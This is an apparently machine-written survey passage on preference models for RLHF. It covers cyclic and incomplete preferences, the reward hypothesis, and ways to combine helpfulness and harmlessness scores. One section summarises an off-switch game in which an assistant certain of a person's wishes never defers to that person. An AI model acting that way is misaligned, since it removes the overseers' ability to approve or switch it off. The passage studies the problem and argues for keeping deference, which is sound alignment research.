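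All the policies in the next table started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The figures are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, as decided by an AI judge and corrected for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Training method | Size of the reward or preference model | With Bradley–Terry | With a general preference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO (self-play) | 2 billion | 40.0% | 36.1% |
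| SPPO (self-play) | 8 billion | 42.6% | 39.5% |
| GPO (self-play) | 2 billion | 42.2% | 37.7% |
| GPO (self-play) | 8 billion | 40.4% | 39.0% |
| Online reinforcement learning | 2 billion | 39.9% | 51.1% |
| Online reinforcement learning | 8 billion | 41.9% | 56.5% |

In the last row, the new method beats a scalar reward by 14.6 points. With both older methods, however, the general preference model did worse than Bradley–Terry after the correction for length. It won more often before the correction, but its answers were much longer. Replacing the reward model therefore can't explain the gain by itself. The rescaling and the controller probably matter a good deal. Both could help even if preferences contained no cycles, by preventing the policy from pursuing one quality at the expense of others.

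Huang and colleagues report 44.75% on the same benchmark for their combined model. Training starts with the ranking part of the score and gradually adds the cyclic part. They used a different set-up, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, found a less favourable result for NLHF. In a test on 500 prompts with a small language model, an AI judge preferred NLHF's answers only 45% of the time against each of two rival methods. At an exact equilibrium, NLHF should be preferred at least half the time, apart from the effect of the KL penalty. But that guarantee applies to the preference model used in training, so it doesn't ensure that a different model, like the judge in this test, will prefer NLHF's answers.

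### Objections to a randomising policy

A developer may not want a model that mixes its answers. Someone who asks the same medical question twice may reasonably expect the same advice. Language models already choose their words partly at random, but a model at the equilibrium in the example would give A to a third of users by design, although 80% of people prefer C to A.

The reply is that any fixed answer would also disappoint a majority. C loses to B 70% of the time, B loses to A 60% of the time, and A loses to C 80% of the time. A developer who needs a fixed answer can choose B, which loses by the smallest margin. The equilibrium can also serve as a shortlist. Ma and colleagues use it to compare AI systems and treat every option with a positive weight as a winner, without requiring anyone to pick among them at random.

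Horwitz and colleagues also object that the equilibrium depends only on average win rates. An answer that half of users love and half find harmful can have the same win rate as one that everybody finds acceptable. They replace the average with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes. NLHF doesn't assume that answers form a ranking, but it still reduces each comparison to the percentage of people who prefer one answer over the other.

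### The cost in data

Pairwise models also tend to need more annotations. Formenti and colleagues illustrate this with a toy case in which K answers have true scores and annotators judge every pair n times. They assume that the probability of choosing answer i over answer j is

P(i beats j) = ½ + r(i) − r(j).

An unrestricted pairwise model estimates each probability from the n judgements of that pair alone. A reward model estimates an answer's score from all K − 1 pairs that include it, so errors in individual pairs partly cancel out. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error in any predicted probability is no more than

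pairwise model: √(log(K(K − 1)/δ) / 2n)
reward model: √(2(K − 1) log(2K/δ) / nK²).

For a given δ, the pairwise model's bound is larger than the reward model's by a factor of order √K, where K is the number of answers. With 100 judgements per pair and 95% confidence, the bounds for 25 answers are 22 percentage points for the pairwise model and 7 for the reward model. For 100 answers they are 25 and 4, so the ratio between them roughly doubles, from 3 to 6.

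These are upper limits on the errors, and the example favours the reward model by assuming that true scores exist. When preferences form a cycle, more data won't correct a reward model. A model fitted to unlimited comparisons from the 60%, 70% and 80% example predicts 40%, 50% and 60%, each 20 points too low. It also predicts the wrong winner between A and B.

Errors in a pairwise model can also have large effects, because the equilibrium can change abruptly. If A beat B 51% of the time instead of 60%, A's weight in the equilibrium would be 39%. At 49%, B would beat both rivals and A's weight would fall to zero. A penalty such as the KL term makes this change more gradual. For a broad class of penalties, Ma and colleagues prove a limit on how far the equilibrium can move for a given change in preferences, and a stronger penalty tightens the limit.

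Real preference models use data more efficiently than the one in the toy case. They apply the same network to every comparison, so what they learn from one pair also affects their predictions for others. A general preference model with few circles has even less freedom, which should reduce the amount of data it needs but also limits which cycles it can represent.

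## Handling answers that cannot be ranked against each other

If people choose A over B half the time, even a pairwise model treats the two answers as equally good. This relies on completeness, the assumption that someone who prefers neither of two options must find them equally good. Many philosophers and economists reject that assumption.

### The small-improvement argument

Suppose someone sends a language model the first chapter of a novel and asks whether it is ready for publishers. A kind answer, K, praises the dialogue and gently suggests another draft. A frank answer, F, explains why the opening will put editors off. A developer then adds one useful note on punctuation to K and calls the result K+. An annotator might judge the three answers like this:

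1. The annotator prefers neither K nor F.
2. The annotator prefers K+ to K.
3. The annotator does not prefer K+ to F.

If K and F were equally good, anything better than K would also be better than F. The second and third judgements rule that out. K and F are therefore incomparable, meaning that neither is preferred and they are not equally good.

No scalar reward fits all three judgements if a higher score always means a preference. The first requires r(K) = r(F) and the second requires r(K+) > r(K). Together they imply r(K+) > r(F), which contradicts the third.

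A single scalar can fit all three judgements if people only prefer one answer to another when the gap between their scores exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of 1, for example, K could score 0, F 0.75 and K+ 1.5. But no set of scores fits if the developer also improves F, and the annotator prefers F+ to F but not to K. K+ must score more than 1 above K and at most 1 above F, so F must score higher than K. The same reasoning about F+ shows that K must score higher than F, which is a contradiction.

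According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Leonard Savage hinted at this argument about preferences in 1954, and Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Joseph Raz applied it to value in 1986, with the example of a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still wouldn't be better than the musical one.

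Raz also thought that some relationships depend on refusing to compare them with money. Most people would be indignant if a stranger offered them money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz held that a person who thinks companionship and money can be compared isn't capable of companionship.

Elizabeth Anderson, in a 1993 book and a later essay, argued that a comparison of overall value has no truth value unless making it serves some practical purpose. Ranking all works of art, for example, would be pointless. Ruth Chang replied that people sometimes do have to compare such things. Her reply applies to RLHF, since a developer who must train a model on one of two answers has a practical reason to compare them. But that reason doesn't guarantee that the annotator will be able to rank them.

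### Ignorance, vagueness or parity

Some philosophers accept that people can't rank such options but deny that the options are incomparable. The annotator may not know enough about the user. An annotator who knew how the novelist takes criticism might see that one answer is better. In that case a true score could exist, and the remedy would be to tell annotators more about the user.

Others attribute such cases to vagueness. Like "bald", "better than" may have borderline cases, in which it is neither true nor false that K is better than F. Broome's *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* calls this "soft" incommensurateness and distinguishes it from the "hard" kind, in which it is false that either option is better and false that they are equal.

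Broome argues that vagueness rules out hard incommensurateness. He uses a "collapsing principle": if it is false that F is better than K, but not false that K is better than F, then K is better. Suppose the developer improves K step by step until it is clearly better than F. If hard incommensurateness has no sharp boundary, there is a stage at which F is definitely not better but it is unclear whether K is. The principle then implies that K is better, which contradicts the assumption that this was unclear.

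Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, finds the principle dubious, and other philosophers have offered counterexamples. *The small improvement argument* (2008) makes the more modest objection that the argument it is named after can't distinguish incomparability from vagueness.

Vagueness would not justify a scalar reward, however. Each way of making "better" precise gives a different ranking, and some of these rankings put K+ above F while others put it below. A developer who fits one score to each answer picks one ranking without evidence that it is the right one.

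Chang accepts the small-improvement argument but thinks it reveals a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". She argues that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and that their fields differ too much for them to be equally creative. But she thinks they can be compared. Mozart was clearly more creative than a bad sculptor, and one can imagine a chain of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, leading up to Michelangelo. Chang thinks no single small step in the chain could make comparison impossible, although critics dispute this.

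Wlodek Rabinowicz defines two options as on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one. If K and F are on a par in this sense, annotators could split evenly between them without anyone being wrong.

### What forced choice does to the data

Most annotation tasks require a choice, so the dataset doesn't record when an annotator couldn't rank the answers. An even split between two answers can have at least three causes, and the Bradley–Terry model gives the answers equal scores in every case. A developer could tell these causes apart with two further tests.

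| Cause of the even split | The same annotators judge K and F again | K+ replaces K |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Their choices vary | Most choose K+ |
| Incomparability | Their choices vary | The split stays close to even |
| A divided population | Most repeat their choice | The split stays close to even |

A false tie also distorts other scores. Suppose annotators choose K+ over K 88% of the time but split evenly between F and each version of K. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison scores K+ about 0.54 above F and K about 0.54 below F, so it predicts that 63% of people prefer K+ to F. If the starting model gives all three answers equally often and β = 0.1, the trained model gives F less than 0.5% of the time, although the annotators had no preference between F and either of the others.

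Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) show in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* how a person with two consistent sets of values can look unreliable. In their model, someone who must choose between incomparable options combines two utilities as w × utility₁ + (1 − w) × utility₂, and the weight w varies a little from one choice to the next.

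For example, suppose answer K beats answer F by 3 on kindness and loses by 3 on frankness. A person gives kindness a weight of w and frankness a weight of 1 − w, where w varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The person then chooses K over F half the time. If a third answer, K+, is better than K by 0.1 on both qualities, the person always chooses K+ over K, but chooses K+ over F only 57% of the time. An algorithm that assumes a single utility function would model the variation in the person's choices as error.

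Forced choice can also bias the data in one direction. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes experiments from 1988 in which Tversky and colleagues compared choosing with matching, where a person adjusts one option until it is as good as the other. The more prominent criterion had more influence when people chose than when they matched. Annotators who can't rank a kind answer against a frank one might therefore tend to pick the answer with whichever quality seems more important in general, and the data would show a majority preference.

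### Experiments on incomplete preferences

Incomplete preferences are hard to observe, because a person who has to choose will choose something. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) looked for them by improving one option in small steps. Participants chose a winning colour, red or black, and then decided which of two urns to draw a ball from. Drawing the winning colour earned €15. Urn B held 100 balls in an unknown mix that never changed. Urn A's mix was known and went from all red to all black over 21 decisions, five balls at a time. Participants could also tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", in which case a random device chose for them.

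Someone with complete preferences should tick that option at most once, because five extra winning balls make Urn A strictly better. But 48% of the 35 participants in the main analysis ticked it at least twice. That analysis excluded another 20 people for choosing a clearly worse option at one of the extremes, but the reported results were similar with everyone included.

The researchers ran another experiment to check whether people were just careless about small differences, replacing Urn B with a guaranteed payment of €7.50. In that experiment, 90% of participants ticked the option at most once. In a third experiment, the researchers raised Urn B's prize to €20, and people ticked the option at higher chances of winning from Urn A, as the theory of incomplete preferences predicts.

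Some participants may have liked leaving the decision to chance. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, added an experiment to separate this explanation from incomplete preferences. About half of the people who had shown the pattern behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, a third behaved as if they liked randomising, and the rest fitted both explanations. If half of all participants show the pattern, incomplete preferences alone explain the behaviour of about a quarter of all participants.

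People may struggle to rank two options because they don't know the facts, such as what is in an urn, or because they have to weigh one value against another, such as kindness against frankness. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, come closer to studying the second problem. They estimated participants' preferences from their responses to monetary gambles, and paid them according to those estimates instead of their individual choices. They found that 39% of participants expressed incomplete preferences, though infrequently. The rate was about the same among people with definite beliefs about the odds, and when the odds were known. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that most incompleteness comes from imprecise tastes, so ignorance of the facts is unlikely to explain all of it. They also found that people were more inconsistent when forced to choose.

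These experiments used bets with only money as the prize. Language model answers differ in many more ways, which could make incomparability more common, but the experiments can't show how much more.

### Recording and representing incomparability

Developers could give annotators a "cannot compare" button, though annotators might press it to save effort. It should be separate from the button for a tie, because Cettolin and Riedl's participants ticked "I am indifferent" when comparing several urns with the same urn, and those urns couldn't all have been equal to it. Leaving incomparable pairs out of the training data, as Christiano and colleagues did, avoids recording a false tie. But the reward model still scores both answers, and the gap between their scores depends on other comparisons.

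To use these labels, a developer needs a model that produces a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several candidates.

- **Multiple utilities.** Each answer gets two or more scores, and A ranks above B only if it is at least as good on all of them and better on one. If K scores (8, 3), F scores (3, 8) and K+ scores (8.1, 3.1), K+ ranks above K, but neither version ranks above or below F.
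- **Interval-valued utilities.** Each answer gets a range, and A ranks above B if A's lowest value exceeds B's highest. This can represent a small improvement to K but not to K and F at once, for the same reason that the threshold failed.
- **CP-nets (conditional preference networks).** These record preferences about one feature given the others, such as "if the user asked for criticism, franker is better". Pairs that the rules don't settle remain unranked.

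Benavoli and colleagues tested the first approach on a simulated person with two hidden utilities. Given a set of options, the person chose one over another if it was better on both utilities, and otherwise kept both options. From 100 choices among 60 options, the method recovered both utilities, up to changes of scale that preserve the order. The options were points on a line and the simulated person followed the assumed rule exactly, so learning several utilities from real annotators would be harder.

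The developer also has to decide which unranked answers are acceptable. Suppose a third answer, M, is fairly kind and frank, scoring (6, 6). If the developer keeps every answer that no other answer beats on both scores, K, F and M all remain. Keeping only the answers that come top on at least one score would remove M, although many users might like that compromise best.

Another approach is to let the user decide. The model could ask the novelist whether they want encouragement or a frank assessment, or give both and explain how they differ. The novelist knows things that the annotator didn't, so this also helps when the answers could be ranked but the annotator lacked the information to do it. But frequent questions are tiresome, and in a long automated task there may be nobody to answer them.

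### Incomplete preferences and human control

Benavoli and colleagues also argue that safe assistance requires AI systems to allow for incomplete preferences. They study a game in which an assistant tries to satisfy a person's preferences but has to learn them from the person's choices. The assistant can carry out a proposal, do nothing, or defer. If it defers, the person either approves the proposal or switches the assistant off, which leaves things as they were. The argument has four steps:

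1. If the person always picks the better option, deferring is at least as good as acting alone.
2. If the person sometimes errs and the assistant is certain what they want, deferring is worse. Suppose the proposal is worth 1, the status quo is worth 0, and the person chooses correctly 90% of the time. Acting is then worth 1 and deferring 0.9.
3. Forced choices between incomparable options make a rational person look as if they err.
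4. An assistant that is certain and has learned from forced choices will therefore never defer. If the person can report incomparability, deferring is no longer worse than acting.

The second step depends heavily on how certain the assistant is. If the proposal is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, acting and doing nothing are both worth 0 on average, while deferring to a person who is right 90% of the time is worth 0.4. An assistant that accounts for its uncertainty may therefore defer even after learning from forced choices. In the paper's 1,000 simulations, an assistant that used only its single best estimate never deferred, while versions that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. The simulations assumed complete preferences, so they support modelling uncertainty but don't show that incompleteness is necessary.

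The third step assumes that the person's average weight is the correct one, so any departure from it is a mistake. If the novelist wants kindness on Monday and frankness on Tuesday, and both wishes are reasonable, deferring to the novelist each day does no harm.

When the proposal and the status quo are incomparable, the fourth step guarantees only that deferring is not worse than acting, and acting is not worse than deferring either. Benavoli and colleagues say that the assistant then takes no action, but the designer has to add this safe default. They also assume that the person keeps the status quo when the options are incomparable. If the person makes genuine errors and the assistant is certain, deferring is again worse than acting, even with incomplete preferences. The argument gives developers a good reason not to treat incomparability as error, but it doesn't establish that a safe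 assistant must have incomplete preferences.

### Choosing without a ranking

A language model has to give some answer. A scalar reward always provides one, but a model can also choose without ranking every answer against the others. Amartya Sen distinguished optimising, which means choosing an option at least as good as every other, from maximising, which means choosing one that is not worse than any other. Choosing either K+ or F counts as maximising, so a model could reasonably give either. Chang thinks only a positive relation between options, such as parity, can justify a choice, so she disagrees when two options are truly incomparable.

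Maximising is open to a well-known objection. Suppose someone swaps a good musical career for a legal career that is not worse. They then swap the legal career for a second musical career, which is slightly worse than the first but not worse than the legal one. Finally, they pay to get the original career back. Each step seems permissible, but they end up where they started with less money. Defenders of completeness conclude that an agent with incomplete preferences can be exploited.

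At least three decision rules prevent this:

- **Keep what you have unless the offer is strictly better.** The musician refuses the legal career and never enters the cycle.
- **Never accept an option worse than one you have already given up or refused.** The musician may take the legal career but then refuses the worse musical one. John Broome defends a similar idea: choosing law over music also means choosing it over anything worse in music. He allows people to change their minds, provided they disown the earlier choice.
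- **Choose a whole plan in advance, and exclude any plan whose outcome is worse than another's.** The musician can plan to end up in law or in the original musical career, but not in the worse one.

Each rule has a drawback. The first can keep an agent in its starting position, the second requires it to remember past options, and the third requires it to foresee future offers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who cite related work by Elliott Thornley, Adam Bales and Sami Petersen, argue that a rational agent doesn't need preferences that fit a utility function.

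Exploitation is hardly a concern for a model that gives the novelist a single answer, because nobody is offering it a series of trades. It matters more for an AI agent that manages money or makes linked decisions over a long period. A complete ranking would also protect such an agent, but the developer would still have to decide whether to put kindness or frankness first, and the risk of exploitation is not a reason to prefer either order.

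## Deciding whether one number can hold several goals

A good answer usually has to serve several goals, so a developer may doubt that a single score should produce the ranking of answers, even when people can rank every pair. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, give the example of a cybersecurity expert who asks a language model for code that looks for weaknesses in a program. Working code would help the expert but could also help an attacker, and a scalar reward has to express both facts in one number.

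### The reward hypothesis

Reinforcement learning usually assumes that one number is enough to express a goal. Richard Sutton stated this assumption as the reward hypothesis, which says that whatever people mean by goals and purposes can be described as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts this hypothesis among three dogmas that have shaped the field.

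In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton made a different claim, that maximising reward can account for intelligence and all its abilities. They argued that even a reward of 1 for every round pebble collected could lead an agent in a rich enough environment to learn about tides, use vehicles and persuade people to help. They also said that a scalar reward can represent attitudes to risk and weighted combinations of goals, and treated methods with several separate goals as solutions to special cases.

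In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argued the opposite of the last point. A scalar is a list with one entry, so a method that handles lists of rewards also handles scalars, but not every method that handles scalars also handles lists. They also argued that a weighted combination can't reach every reasonable compromise between goals.

Part of their case comes from biology. Evolution may select for one thing, reproduction, but animals have separate drives for food, water and company. Pain calls for an immediate response, whereas hunger can wait for hours or days. The brain may compare these drives in a common currency, but their relative values change with the situation, so food is worth more to a hungry animal. A scalar reward can also depend on the situation and value food more when the animal is hungry, which weakens this evidence.

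Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent maximising a scalar could in theory develop several internal goals, as animals did under natural selection. They think building in the goals separately is more practical. They also think it is safer, because an agent rewarded only for collecting pebbles resembles the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that uses up all available resources to make paperclips.

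In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues distinguish Sutton's reward hypothesis from a later hypothesis about intelligence. Preference modelling depends only on Sutton's, because a developer needs the reward to describe what people want but doesn't need a theory of intelligence.

### Adding up helpfulness and harmlessness

Suppose that the model can give the security expert three answers, each with a score from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for harmlessness.

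| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Full code | 1 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0 | 1 |
| Partial help | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A developer who gives helpfulness a weight of w and harmlessness a weight of 1 − w gets totals of w and 1 − w for the first two answers and 0.4 for partial help. One of the first two totals is always at least 0.5, so partial help never wins. Yet each of the other answers scores lower than partial help on one goal, so partial help lies on the Pareto frontier. An option is on this frontier if no other option is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. No weighted sum ranks partial help first because the frontier bends inwards at that point. If partial help scored 0.6 on both goals, it would win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

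The weighted sum also makes the model's behaviour change abruptly. The best answer is a refusal at w = 0.49 and the full code at w = 0.51.

A KL penalty makes the jump more gradual, but training still doesn't favour the compromise, partial help. If the starting model gives the three answers equally often, training makes partial help rarer for every choice of w and β. With w = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, its share falls from 33% to 16%.

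Defenders of weighted sums can reply that the model could toss a coin between the full code and the refusal. Its answers would then average 0.5 on both goals, which beats partial help on both. If such random mixtures count as options, partial help is no longer on the frontier.

But each user gets either full code or a refusal, not an average of the two, and refusing one user does not prevent an attack by another who got the code. An average is a reasonable basis for a goal such as low running costs, where a cheap answer makes up for an expensive one, but a poor basis for a goal that every answer should meet.

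A different formula solves the problem and still produces a single scalar. If each answer's reward is the lower of its two scores, the rewards are 0, 0 and 0.4. With β = 0.1, the trained model then gives partial help 96% of the time. The example is therefore evidence against adding up scores, but not against other scalar rewards.

This limits what the example shows about standard RLHF. Bao and colleagues describe prevailing methods as collapsing several goals into a weighted sum. That description fits a developer who trains separate scores and adds them, but a reward model trained on overall choices doesn't have to add separate scores. If annotators choose partial help over both alternatives, the model can learn to score partial help highest.

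### When a scalar is sufficient

Bowling and colleagues set out exactly which conditions a goal must meet for Sutton's hypothesis to hold. They describe a goal as a preference between lotteries over histories, where a history is everything an agent observes and does. The first four conditions are von Neumann and Morgenstern's: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. A goal that meets these four has a utility for each whole history.

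However, reinforcement learning usually needs a reward for each step. A developer could set each step's reward to the change in utility it brings, but that reward might depend on everything that happened before. The fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference, ensures that the reward depends only on the latest step. Putting the same event before two histories must scale the preference between them by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, that depends only on the event. If history A is better than history B by 10 and γ = 0.9, then the event followed by A must be better by 9 than the event followed by B. Bowling and colleagues prove that a suitable step-by-step reward exists if and only if all five conditions hold.

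Standard RLHF for language models does not need the fifth condition, because the reward model scores a whole answer and its score can depend on any combination of features of the text. The first four conditions still matter, because a trained model samples its answers from a probability distribution, which makes it a lottery over answers.

Some sensible-looking goals break them. Suppose a developer wants to maximize average helpfulness while keeping the average safety margin at 0 or above. Answer C is a refusal with helpfulness 0 and safety margin 1.

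| Policy | Average helpfulness | Average safety margin | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Always B | 3 | −1 | No |
| Half A, half C | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Half B, half C | 1.5 | 0 | Yes |

The developer prefers A to B, but prefers the mixture of B and C to the mixture of A and C. This reversal violates independence, so no scalar reward can represent the goal. But the goal may not be worth representing, because under this rule, refusing more requests allows the model to give dangerous answers to other requests. A developer who finds that perverse should apply the limit to each answer separately, which a scalar reward can do by giving a very low score to any answer that fails.

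Under strict priority, or lexicographic order, the developer compares answers on harmlessness first and uses helpfulness only to break ties. This violates continuity. Vamplew and colleagues say that a scalar can't represent such an order, which is true when both scores vary continuously. But if harmlessness comes in whole levels from 0 to 10 and helpfulness runs from 0 to 1, the score 2 × harmlessness + helpfulness ranks individual answers correctly.

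The two rules can disagree when a change carries risk. Suppose a change to the model raises helpfulness by 0.1 but has a 1% chance of lowering harmlessness by one level. Strict priority rejects the change, while the score accepts it because the expected loss is only 0.02. With a factor of 1,000 instead of 2, the score would reject this change too, but it would still accept one with a one-in-a-million chance of the same loss. Many people would prefer the score in that case, since strict priority gives up any amount of helpfulness to avoid the smallest risk.

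Psychologists have shown that people often violate these conditions. Bowling and colleagues answer that the goals people express are distinct from how they behave in pursuing them. That answer is of limited use for RLHF, which has to infer the goals from behaviour, namely annotators' choices.

### Which impossibility results apply to language models

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, which is a reward that depends only on the current step. This holds whether a task is defined as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of sequences of actions. One such task is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, when any direction will do. No Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the rest. Two of the researchers, Singh and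 Precup, also co-wrote *Reward is Enough*.

Similarly, an RLHF reward that scores each answer on its own can't represent a requirement to treat different prompts evenly. Suppose users ask for jokes about two rival politicians. The developer would accept a model that jokes about both or declines both, but not one that jokes about only one of them. If joking about both and declining both achieve the highest possible average score, then joking and declining must each be a best answer to each prompt, so joking about one politician and declining the other scores just as well.

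The difficulty disappears within a single answer, because a reward model that reads the whole text can give high scores to consistent British spelling and to consistent American spelling, and a low score to a mixture. Bowling and colleagues trace this type of counterexample to the fifth condition, and mention later work that removes it by adding to the description of the agent's situation.

Abel and colleagues tested how common inexpressible tasks are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four situations and three possible actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. People don't choose goals at random, so the experiment doesn't show how often real goals are inexpressible. The researchers also give an efficient algorithm that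 either constructs a suitable reward or determines that none exists, when the environment is fully known.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study three kinds of goal that come up in practice.

Skalse and Abate assume that a system has several rewards and ranks policies by the average total they earn on each. They prove that one scalar reward can reproduce the ranking only if a weighted sum of the rewards does. Except in trivial cases, one scalar reward therefore cannot express maximising the lowest average, giving one average strict priority, or maximising one average while keeping another above a limit. The theorem applies to RLHF when a developer's goals concern averages over many answers, but not when they set a rule for each answer, such as taking the lower of its two scores.

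The theorem also requires the reward to rank every policy correctly, including bad ones. Skalse and Abate show that if a task is just one fixed policy that never randomises, some reward always makes that policy optimal. They choose the stricter test because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward has to rank imperfect policies as well. They leave open how much worse a system does when its developer uses a scalar reward to approximate a goal that no scalar reward can express.

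A developer who is cautious about risk might prefer a model whose answers always score 5 to one whose answers score 11 half the time and 0 otherwise, even though the second averages 5.5. Economists represent such caution by applying a curve that flattens out, such as a square root, to the scores. The averages then become 2.2 and 1.7, which favours the reliable model. When each answer gets one score, a developer can apply the curve to that score. When rewards add up over many steps, applying it to each reward generally fails, because the sum of the square roots is not the square root of the sum. Skalse and Abate prove that, under standard discounting, the only changes to the rewards that preserve the order of all possible sequences are ones that rescale the total, add a constant to it, or both.

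They note an exception for tree-shaped environments, in which no two paths lead to the same state. Text generation has this shape if the current state includes all the text written so far. The result therefore matters for agents that collect rewards over a long task, but hardly matters for RLHF that scores whole answers.

Some instructions concern what an agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". Skalse and Abate call these tasks modal. In any one environment, a developer can list the situations from which the agent can't return and penalise them. But that list changes with the environment, so no single reward works in every one. This would matter for a coding agent told never to change files in a way it couldn't undo, but a model that only writes one answer rarely faces the problem.

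Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, describes how alignment research has moved from judging whole responses to judging individual steps, because errors and merits are unevenly spread through long outputs. Developers who score individual steps and add up the scores face the limits that whole-answer scoring avoids.

### Separate scores, limits and priorities

A developer who wants more control can train one reward model for each attribute, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and choose a rule for combining their scores. The table applies seven such rules to the three answers for the security expert, without a KL penalty.

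| Rule | What the model gives | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum favouring helpfulness | Full code | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted sum favouring harmlessness | Refusal | 0 | 1 |
| Harmlessness first, helpfulness to break ties | Refusal | 0 | 1 |
| Most helpful, with average harmlessness at least 0.4 | Full code 60%, refusal 40% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Most helpful, with every answer's harmlessness at least 0.4 | Partial help | 0.4 | 0.4 |
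| Highest value for the lower of the two averages | Full code 50%, refusal 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Highest value for the lower score of each answer | Partial help | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The rules about averages produce mixtures of extreme answers, while the rules about each answer produce the compromise. A developer who writes "harmlessness must be at least 0.4" without saying whether it applies to the average or to each answer could get either result.

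Limits and lower-of-two rules require more information from the data than weighted sums do. Comparisons between answers to one prompt don't determine the zero point of each score. Adding 1 to every helpfulness score in the example doesn't change the order under a weighted sum. Under the lower-of-two rule, however, the rewards become 0 for the full code, 1 for the refusal and 0.4 for partial help, so the refusal now ranks first. A developer who wants such a rule has to fix the zero point, for instance by having annotators rate each answer against a written standard.

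Strict priority also has a practical weakness. Learned scores are long decimals that almost never tie, so the second goal would rarely affect which answer is chosen. Treating all answers above some level of harmlessness as equally harmless solves this, but it largely turns the priority into a minimum requirement.

Bao and colleagues recommend limits and priorities for cases where a high score on one goal could hide a serious failure on another. They also propose using separate scores to detect such cases. If the helpfulness and harmlessness models rank a set of answers in nearly opposite orders, the goals conflict, and the system should perhaps ask a question or pass the case to a person.

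Bao and colleagues ran a pilot test of four current models on 91 artificial prompts that involved conflicting goals, legitimate disagreement or missing information. Of the 364 responses, only 13.7%, about 50, both recognised the difficulty and dealt with it suitably. Counting partial successes raised the figure to 27.2%. Some failed responses looked cautious but included no question about whether the user had authorisation. Bao and colleagues present the pilot as a demonstration, not as a measure of how often models fail in general use. None of the models was trained with limits or priorities, so the pilot can't show that scalar rewards caused the failures or that the proposed methods would prevent them.

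### Sets of policies

Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, avoid choosing the weights in advance by training many policies and letting each user pick one. They work on simulated control tasks. The environment has several rewards that the system can't see, for example for forward speed, jump height and energy use, and each teacher cares about these in different proportions. Training has four steps:

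1. The system explores without a goal, looking for situations unlike those it has already visited.
2. Each teacher compares pairs of short clips, and a separate Bradley–Terry reward model learns from that teacher's choices.
3. The system trains a set of policies, each on a different weighting of the teachers' scores. The policies share their recorded experience, and the weightings shift during training to cover the useful trade-offs.
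4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the system rescores its old experience whenever the reward models change.

Adikari and colleagues tested the method on four tasks: a lunar lander, two simulated running or hopping robots, and a robot arm that closes a drawer. They averaged the results over five random seeds. The method tracked their "oracle" comparison on both goals at once more closely than the rival methods did.

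One part of the design would be hard to use with human annotators. Each question asks the teacher to judge two clips under a slightly different trade-off, so that the reward model can learn about the underlying rewards separately. A person might struggle to say which answer would be better if brevity mattered a little more. Adikari and colleagues report that the method still finds effective compromises with ordinary reward models, which don't need such questions.

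The larger limitation is that every policy in the set maximises a weighted sum. In the security example, even a thousand policies with different weightings would offer the expert only full code or a refusal, never partial help. A set of policies that use limits instead of weightings could include partial help, since a policy with a minimum harmlessness of 0.4 for every answer would choose it.

The closest result for language models is the gain Umer and colleagues reported with a general preference model, but their method also combines its scores in a weighted sum.

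### Combining the scores in the end

Even if a developer keeps several scores, the model has to give one answer, so something must combine them. A defender of scalar rewards can say that the alternatives only postpone combining the scores into a single number.

A single number can represent several goals when it scores individual answers. A language model with a length limit can give only finitely many answers, and any complete and consistent ranking of them can be written as a score. For example, the rule "most helpful, with every answer's harmlessness at least 0.4" is equivalent to a reward that equals helpfulness for answers that pass and −1,000 for answers that fail. A person who can't rank two of the answers would dispute the assumption of a complete ranking, but that objection is about incomparability and would arise with a single goal too.

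The objection is only half right for goals about averages. Skalse and Abate sketch a training method for any goal that is a smooth function of the averages. At each step, the system calculates how much a small rise in each average would improve the overall goal, and uses those amounts as weights. Suppose the goal is average helpfulness times average harmlessness. When the averages are 0.8 and 0.2, helpfulness gets a weight of 0.2 and harmlessness 0.8, so training works mainly on harmlessness. Each step uses one number, but its formula keeps changing, and no fixed reward would rank policies the same way as the overall goal.

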